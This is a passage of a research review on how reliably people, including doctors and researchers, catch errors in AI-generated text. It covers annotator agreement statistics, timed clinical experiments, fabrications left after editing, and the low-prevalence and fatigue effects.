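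Asking reviewers to mark their doubts can help find these cases. In the VeriTrail study, alpha was 0.68 on the 56% of claims for which no annotator reported uncertainty, and 0.38 on the rest. An earlier study, AmbiFC, made a similar comparison using passages of at most 20 sentences and found alphas of 0.55 and 0.21. But reviewers can also feel unsure because a source is long or a rule is unclear, so these marks don't prove that a claim is ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disagreements in VeriTrail and found both annotation errors and reasonable differences in interpretation.

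### One label or all the verdicts

Studies that measure detection normally combine several verdicts into one reference label. The practical argument is that an editor has to either publish a sentence or change it, and can't choose between these from a split verdict. Combining verdicts also removes many individual mistakes. After training, the TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% when two agreed. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the majority of five annotators matched the researchers' labels on 90% of added arguments and 94% of dropped ones, even though alpha was only 0.60 and 0.73 respectively.

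A majority vote can hide a serious minority concern, so Chen, Jiang and colleagues treated small and large disagreements differently. Three annotators rated each decision's potential harm from 0 to 3, and the researchers normally used the middle rating. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2 therefore became 1. Ratings of 0, 1 and 3 went to a senior physician, because one annotator saw no harm and another saw a possible risk of death or permanent injury. About 23% of decisions needed this review, because of the harm ratings or for other reasons. Senior physicians also reviewed a random tenth of the remaining decisions and changed only 2% of those enough to cross one of the study's main thresholds, which suggests that most of the important disagreements had already reached them.

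The argument for keeping all the verdicts is that a single label makes a contested claim look settled. Suppose 60% of competent reviewers would pass a claim and 40% would flag it. If the reference label is "supported", a study will count every flag as a false alarm. On claims like this, an ordinary competent reviewer could expect to score only 60%, and one who scores lower than a colleague might have interpreted the claims differently rather than checked them less well. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest that future studies publish the distribution of verdicts alongside the final label.

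The distribution of reviewers' verdicts reflects mistakes as well as reasonable differences. A claim with three passes and two flags may be ambiguous, or the two reviewers who flagged it may have missed the same paragraph. Five verdicts also give only a rough estimate of how a larger group would split. If 60% of the larger group would pass the claim, the share of passes among five reviewers has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

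Researchers can avoid most of these problems by saving every original verdict and settling only disagreements that have a clear cause, such as an overlooked passage. They can then report detection rates with and without the claims still in dispute. If an aid improves detection only when those claims are included, it may be moving people towards one reading of ambiguous text instead of helping them find errors.

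### Testing whether a format raises agreement

An experiment can also measure agreement as an outcome. An organisation might test whether quoted passages make its reviewers more consistent, so that the decision on a document depends less on who checks it. The plan described earlier, with 200 claims and 12 verdicts per claim in each version, would allow this test.

Researchers first calculate alpha separately for the plain and annotated versions. They then need an interval for the difference, because a few claims can change it a lot. In the example of 100 claims, only ten received any flags, so the kappa of 0.29 has a wide 95% interval, from about −0.07 to 0.65.

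A bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the study's own data, can provide the interval:

1. Draw claims at random from the study, allowing the same claim to appear more than once, until the sample has as many claims as the original.
2. Keep all the verdicts on each drawn claim, in both versions.
3. Calculate alpha for each version and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

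If the range excludes zero, chance variation between claims is unlikely to explain the difference. When several claims come from one document, as in that plan, researchers should draw whole documents, because claims that share a source tend to be easy or hard together. Either method accounts only for variation in the material, so if a study has only a few reviewers, its result may not apply to other people.

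*The effects of delayed auditory feedback*, an experiment on speech, used a similar method. Listeners marked whether each recording contained a speaking error, and the researchers compared agreement between conditions using 5,000 pairs of bootstrap samples. They measured agreement with AC1 because they expected the error rate to vary between conditions and wanted a statistic less sensitive to it. Their conditions contained different recordings, so they sampled each condition separately. In a study that shows the same claims in two formats, resampling each claim with both sets of verdicts gives a more accurate interval.

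The choice of statistic can change which format appears to produce more agreement. The table below shows how much two reviewers from the same group would agree if they made their mistakes independently. It uses the detection and false-alarm rates calculated earlier for two groups in the experiment by Irons and colleagues.

| | Full article | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 77% | 83% |
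| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| AC1 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Detection rate | 74% | 40% |

The explanations make reviewers more consistent by percentage agreement and AC1, but less consistent by kappa. Both results occur because people with explanations rarely flag anything. A study of agreement should therefore name its main statistic before collecting data and report how often people flagged claims in each format. In practice, agreement among reviewers with explanations could be higher than the table suggests, because they would all read the same explanation and might make the same mistake.

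### Shared mistakes

The rate at which two reviewers agree limits their average accuracy but doesn't determine it. When they disagree about whether a claim is supported, one matches the reference label and the other doesn't. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. So if they agree on a share A of claims, their average accuracy must be between (1 − A) ÷ 2 and (1 + A) ÷ 2. This range widens as agreement rises, from 15–85% when reviewers agree on 70% of claims to 4–96% when they agree on 92%.

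AI advice can raise agreement between reviewers without improving their accuracy. As an extreme example, suppose 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, and an assistant correctly flags 12 of them and passes everything else. If two reviewers copy its verdicts, they agree on every claim and have a kappa of 1, but both miss the same 18 unsupported claims. Real reviewers don't copy every verdict, but in the experiments with a second AI, wrong advice often pulled people towards the wrong answer.

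Two AI systems can also agree with each other when both are wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues had an AI model label the TRIVIA+ answers, and about 75% of its labels were correct. They then tested a detector that used the same kind of instructions with a few examples added. The detector matched the model's labels on 93% of answers but the human-verified labels on only 74%. If the model and the detector had made independent mistakes, they would have agreed on about 62%. The three percentages imply that both mislabeled the same 22% of answers, so comparing the model's labels with the detector's would have missed most of the model's errors.

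Human annotators share mistakes too, though apparently less often. If the TRIVIA+ annotators had each been right 77% of the time and had made independent mistakes on a two-way choice, about 92% of the verdicts that two of them agreed on would have been right. The actual figure was 89%, which is only slightly lower. But the annotators chose from four labels, so independent mistakes would have matched less often and the expected figure would have been above 92%.

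Researchers can test whether an aid produces useful agreement by calculating agreement separately for claims the aid got right and claims it got wrong. They should also report how often the majority of reviewers was wrong in each group. If quoted passages help people read the evidence correctly, more reviewers should reach the right verdict, including on claims where the software chose a poor passage. If reviewers are only following the aid, they will also agree more on the claims it gets wrong, and more errors will get past every reviewer.

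## Do the results hold for professionals, long documents and rare errors?

Professionals also miss errors in AI text, and in one experiment doctors missed most of them. AI saves professionals the most time when they would otherwise search a long record or write a document themselves. There is little evidence on rare errors or tiredness.

Most experiments on checking use paid online participants, short texts and material in which 30–50% of the answers are wrong. A doctor signing a discharge summary knows the subject, is responsible for the result, may have hundreds of notes to check it against and might read many summaries before one contains a serious error. Expertise and responsibility should help the doctor catch errors, but long records and rare errors should make it harder.

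### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which doctors can edit before sending. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafts. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and one missed signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

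Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 65% missed each error, so for each draft, at least a fifth edited it but left the error in. Counting edits would therefore overstate how many errors the doctors addressed. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors on average. Only one doctor corrected all four errors, yet 90% considered the drafts trustworthy.

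The doctors' detection rate of about one third is lower than the 40% calculated for members of the public who saw AI explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because two of the four medical errors required a doctor to recognise an emergency rather than compare a claim with a source. All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the medical experiment doesn't show how many would have missed the same emergencies when writing their own replies.

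Wrong AI verdicts also mislead specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
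|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the harm from wrong advice, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with it. A mammogram has no passage to look up, so radiologists might resist wrong advice better when checking a written report against a source.

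### Review times for clinical documents

Four experiments timed doctors with and without AI help:

- Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency doctors in Seoul produce short discharge notes.
- Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to write documents about six invented patients or to edit AI drafts. Seventeen completed the task.
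- Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, had three doctors and a medical student in New York fill in a research database from patients' records.
- Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, had eight doctors answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure.

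| Task | Time with AI help | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge note (Song and colleagues) | Median of 32.0 seconds instead of 69.5 | Yes |
| Discharge summary (Takayama and colleagues) | About 59 seconds shorter | No |
| Referral letter (Takayama and colleagues) | About 53 seconds longer | No |
| Database entry for one patient (Neuse and colleagues) | Median of 3.6 minutes instead of 9.4 | Yes |
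| Questions about one patient (Verma and colleagues) | Mean of 9.5 minutes instead of 10.3 | No |

These comparisons differ from most of the earlier ones, which gave everybody the same AI text and varied the checking aid. Here, people without AI help had to write the document or find the information themselves. An AI draft can therefore save time overall even if it takes a while to check.

The estimate of time saved on discharge notes may be too high. Each doctor wrote notes for 50 patients by hand, took an hour's break and then edited AI drafts for the same 50 patients. The doctors already knew the cases, which would make the drafts quicker to review and errors easier to notice.

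Doctors' review improved the AI drafts in the Kyoto experiment but not clearly in the Seoul one. In Kyoto, specialists scored each document from 0 to 10 without knowing how it had been produced. Unedited AI drafts averaged 6.0 for discharge summaries and 5.3 for referrals, edited drafts averaged 7.8 and 8.0, and documents that doctors wrote themselves averaged 6.9 and 6.8. In Seoul, unedited drafts scored slightly higher for correctness than edited ones (4.45 against 4.38 out of 5), although the difference was no longer significant when the researchers used only the first rating of each case. Review may have helped less in Seoul because the drafts were already good and left doctors little to add.

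The statistical significance of the Kyoto time differences depends on the analysis. In the main analysis, which allowed for several documents coming from the same doctor, neither difference was significant (p = 0.18 and 0.08). When Takayama and colleagues treated every document as independent, both were (p = 0.047 and 0.002).

### Errors left after a quick review

Doctors can leave more fabrications in an AI draft than in a colleague's draft when they have little time. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), ten trainee doctors in New York edited summaries of 100 hospital stays. They had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to edit each summary, and they did not know whether a doctor or an AI had written it.

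Senior doctors then compared the two edited versions in 200 evaluations. They judged the doctor-written version to be freer of fabrications in 26% and the AI version in 9.5%, and saw no difference in the rest. Most of the differences were slight, and the edited AI summaries were more complete. The comparison covers only the errors left after editing, so it doesn't give a detection rate. The AI summaries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer models may make fewer errors.

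A full check can take far longer than three minutes. According to Clinical Trials Arena, a study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel found that a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, reports an average editing time of 4.5 minutes per note in simulations. The texts differ, but the size of the gap suggests that ordinary editing covers only part of a full check.

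Doctors can also misjudge how much time AI summaries save them. TechTarget reports that 11 hospital doctors in a pilot at a Stanford Health Care inpatient unit received AI-drafted summaries with citations for ten weeks. They used AI text in 57% of their final notes for 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that the doctors had less burnout by their own account, but the time saved was modest compared with the reduction in effort they perceived. In the heart-failure experiment, seven of the eight doctors said the summaries would save them time, but the measured saving was not significant.

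Savings in everyday use can be small too. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which AI drafts cut the time doctors took to answer a message by about 20 seconds. The researchers noted that reviewing and editing the drafts might offset some of the long-term gain.

### Researchers checking extracted data

People who write systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, have to copy data from each study into a table. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared having versions of Anthropic's Claude extract the data and a person verify them with having people do all the work. The comparison took place during six real reviews and covered 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

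| | AI extraction with human verification | Human extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |

Using AI also saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the researchers found time hard to track consistently. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, explains that blinded judges assessed the results and that the reference standard was an enhanced form of human extraction.

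The two-point difference in incorrect items is less certain than the published intervals imply. The intervals match a calculation that treats all 9,341 items as independent, but items from the same study are likely to be easy or hard together. The figures also describe the finished data, so they don't show how many of Claude's errors the verifiers caught. They do support the claim that verified AI extraction was about as accurate as human extraction and took less time.

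Smaller studies also recorded shorter times with AI. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, AI extraction with human review took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than human extraction. In the randomised trial *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, people averaged 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, but the difference was not significant. Every extraction in that trial was correct, with or without AI, so the task was too easy to show whether AI help affects errors.

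There is less evidence on other professions. The experiment by Quériaux and colleagues comes closest to a timed test with analysts, but it had only ten bank staff, and they were looking up test results rather than judging claims. There appear to be no comparable timed experiments with lawyers or journalists. Lawyers' and journalists' results could differ from doctors', because a lawyer can look up a cited case and a journalist can phone a source.

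### What people check without instructions

In most experiments, participants have to judge every claim, so the results can't show which claims people would choose to check. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers each spend 30 minutes using AI tools for work they had already planned, thinking aloud as they went. The participants knew the study was about how they looked for information, but not that it was about verification.

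Nine of the 16 participants said they didn't trust these tools. Even so, six accepted responses after noticing an inaccuracy in them. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model and decided that "it amounts to the same thing". The same person did check details about the dataset, which mattered more for the task.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for something like a paper or thesis. This could be efficient, since people don't use much of what they read in their final text. But a wrong claim can influence which papers they read next, and a half-hour session is too short to show whether participants went back to check it.

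When participants summarised a paper they already knew, they often went back to it if something in the summary seemed wrong. They were less able to recognise errors in summaries of unfamiliar papers, but often accepted these without checking.

A successful check could also lead a participant to stop checking. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations in the past, looked up one of four quotations, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph and judged it correct. The participant did not check the other three.

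Some checks failed even though people made the effort:

- Searching a paper for the AI's exact words found nothing when the AI had paraphrased the text.
- Asking the AI for sources three times brought one participant fabricated references and the same two links, which were only partly relevant.
- Sources with relevant titles turned out not to support the claim.
- One participant rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

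Visani Scozzi and colleagues studied a small sample of PhD students and postdoctoral researchers. They had no reference labels, so they couldn't calculate how many errors participants missed. Thinking aloud in front of an observer may also have made participants more careful than usual.

When people check only some claims, a detection rate from an experiment applies only to those claims. Suppose a reviewer catches 74% of the errors in the claims they check, but checks only 30% of claims and accepts the rest. If errors are equally common in checked and unchecked claims, the reviewer catches about 22% of all errors. The reviewer would do better by checking the most doubtful or important claims.

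### Rare errors and the low-prevalence effect

People searching for something tend to miss a larger share of it when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

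After seeing many pictures without a target, people stopped searching sooner. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues attributed the effect mainly to people becoming less willing to report a target, with little loss in their ability to tell targets from other objects.

The same thing could happen with AI text. A reviewer who has found 50 claims in a row supported may read the next passage less carefully or demand a clearer contradiction before flagging a claim. But the effect might be smaller if reviewers have to record a verdict on every claim, because they can't abandon the search as easily as someone scanning a picture.

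Serious errors can be rare in AI-written clinical notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from such notes. Hallucinations made up 1.47% of the sentences, and 44% of those hallucinations could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is about one serious hallucination in every 155 sentences. By contrast, 22% of the drafts in the experiment by Biro and colleagues contained a serious error.

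Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. This is plausible, but the experiment had only one error rate, so we can't tell whether the doctors missed errors because they were rare or because they were hard to notice. The radiologists' experiment has the same limitation. Its ten correct suggestions at the start may have increased trust, but no group began with a mixture of right and wrong ones for comparison.

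Results were more encouraging for one naturally occurring error in Seoul. Song and colleagues found a single fabrication among the 50 AI drafts: a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. With six verdicts on one error, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The doctors had also already written their own note about the patient, so they had reason to know that nobody had applied a splint.

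Researchers don't appear to have tested the low-prevalence effect directly on AI text. A test would show people the same errors among different numbers of sound claims. At an error rate of 1.47%, a reviewer would have to read about 1,360 sentences to see 20 errors.

### Long documents and omissions

People can't read a very long source in full for every check, so they also miss things when they work without AI. In the database experiment, the typical patient had 279 notes of about 1,500 characters each. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than four hours, but the median time without AI was 9.4 minutes.

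Neuse and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 68% to 89% with AI help. The software gave a value for each database field and highlighted the supporting text. Accuracy improved most for information scattered across several notes. They suggest that people searching by hand may stop at the first plausible value. AI made little difference to the time spent on easy items, such as smoking history. The size of the gain in accuracy is uncertain because only four people took part and one clinician set the reference labels.

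This benefit is larger than in most experiments with short texts, where source links saved time but rarely improved accuracy. A likely reason is that people can find the evidence in a short text without help. But when the software missed a value, the reviewer saw no sign that there was one to look for.

When doctors in the heart-failure experiment had an AI summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5% of the questions, although it listed its sources and the full record was available. Their answers were 88.0% accurate when they used the summary and 86.4% when they relied on the record. The researchers had not planted errors in the summaries, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an important statement were wrong. Some doctors disliked having to scroll to the bottom of the summary to see where a statement came from.

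Omissions are a particular problem with long sources, because reviewers have to read the text that the AI left out to find them. They were the most common errors in the data extraction study by Gartlehner and colleagues, both with and without AI, and in the 800 routine radiology reports in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. But an omission isn't always a failure of checking. In the Seoul study, six AI drafts left something out, and doctors omitted the same item from 21 of the 36 notes they wrote by hand about those patients, perhaps because they considered it unimportant.

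*CARE* (2026) tested a system that flags source sentences possibly missing from an AI summary. Coverage of the omitted content rose from 50.4% to 79.0% with the flags. However, a sentence counted as covered if either the reviewer highlighted it or the software displayed it, so a reviewer could ignore a flag and still get credit for it. The three reviewers were also co-authors. Both problems make the result weak evidence that flags help doctors catch omissions.

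### Long sessions and fatigue

People can get faster during a session, which makes fatigue hard to measure. In the heart-failure experiment, doctors averaged 12.5 minutes on their first patient and 8.6 on their last. Eight patients took each doctor about 80 minutes, so practice apparently outweighed tiredness over that period. Factory inspectors' detection declined over a shift, which suggests that a full working day could be different.

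The Kyoto trial can't separate the two effects. Every doctor worked through the six patients in the same order, so a change in speed or quality could come from practice, fatigue or the difficulty of the later cases. Randomising the order would solve this.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators of AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. It suggests that the workload probably added to their mental strain and to drift in their judgements. If so, tired reviewers might catch obvious contradictions but miss errors in text that looks well researched. An experiment could test this hypothesis by comparing verdicts from early and late in a long session.

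### Which findings have been tested with professionals

| Finding from earlier experiments | Evidence from professionals |
|---|---|
| People accept many wrong AI answers | Repeated with primary care doctors |
| Wrong AI verdicts make people less accurate | Repeated with radiologists, but on images |
| Source links save time | A large saving on database entries, but no clear saving on questions about heart-failure patients |
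| Many errors come with high confidence | Similar in pathologists' diagnoses, which did not involve AI text |
| Evidence without a verdict does less harm than a verdict | Apparently untested |
| Showing opposing evidence helps people reject doubtful sentences | Apparently untested |
| First-person hedges reduce acceptance of wrong answers | Apparently untested |

Where studies haven't tested professionals, expertise could make checking better or worse. A specialist may notice that an AI has misread a quotation when a member of the public would not, but may also skip the source because the answer looks familiar, as some of the academic researchers did when they recognised an author or a concept.
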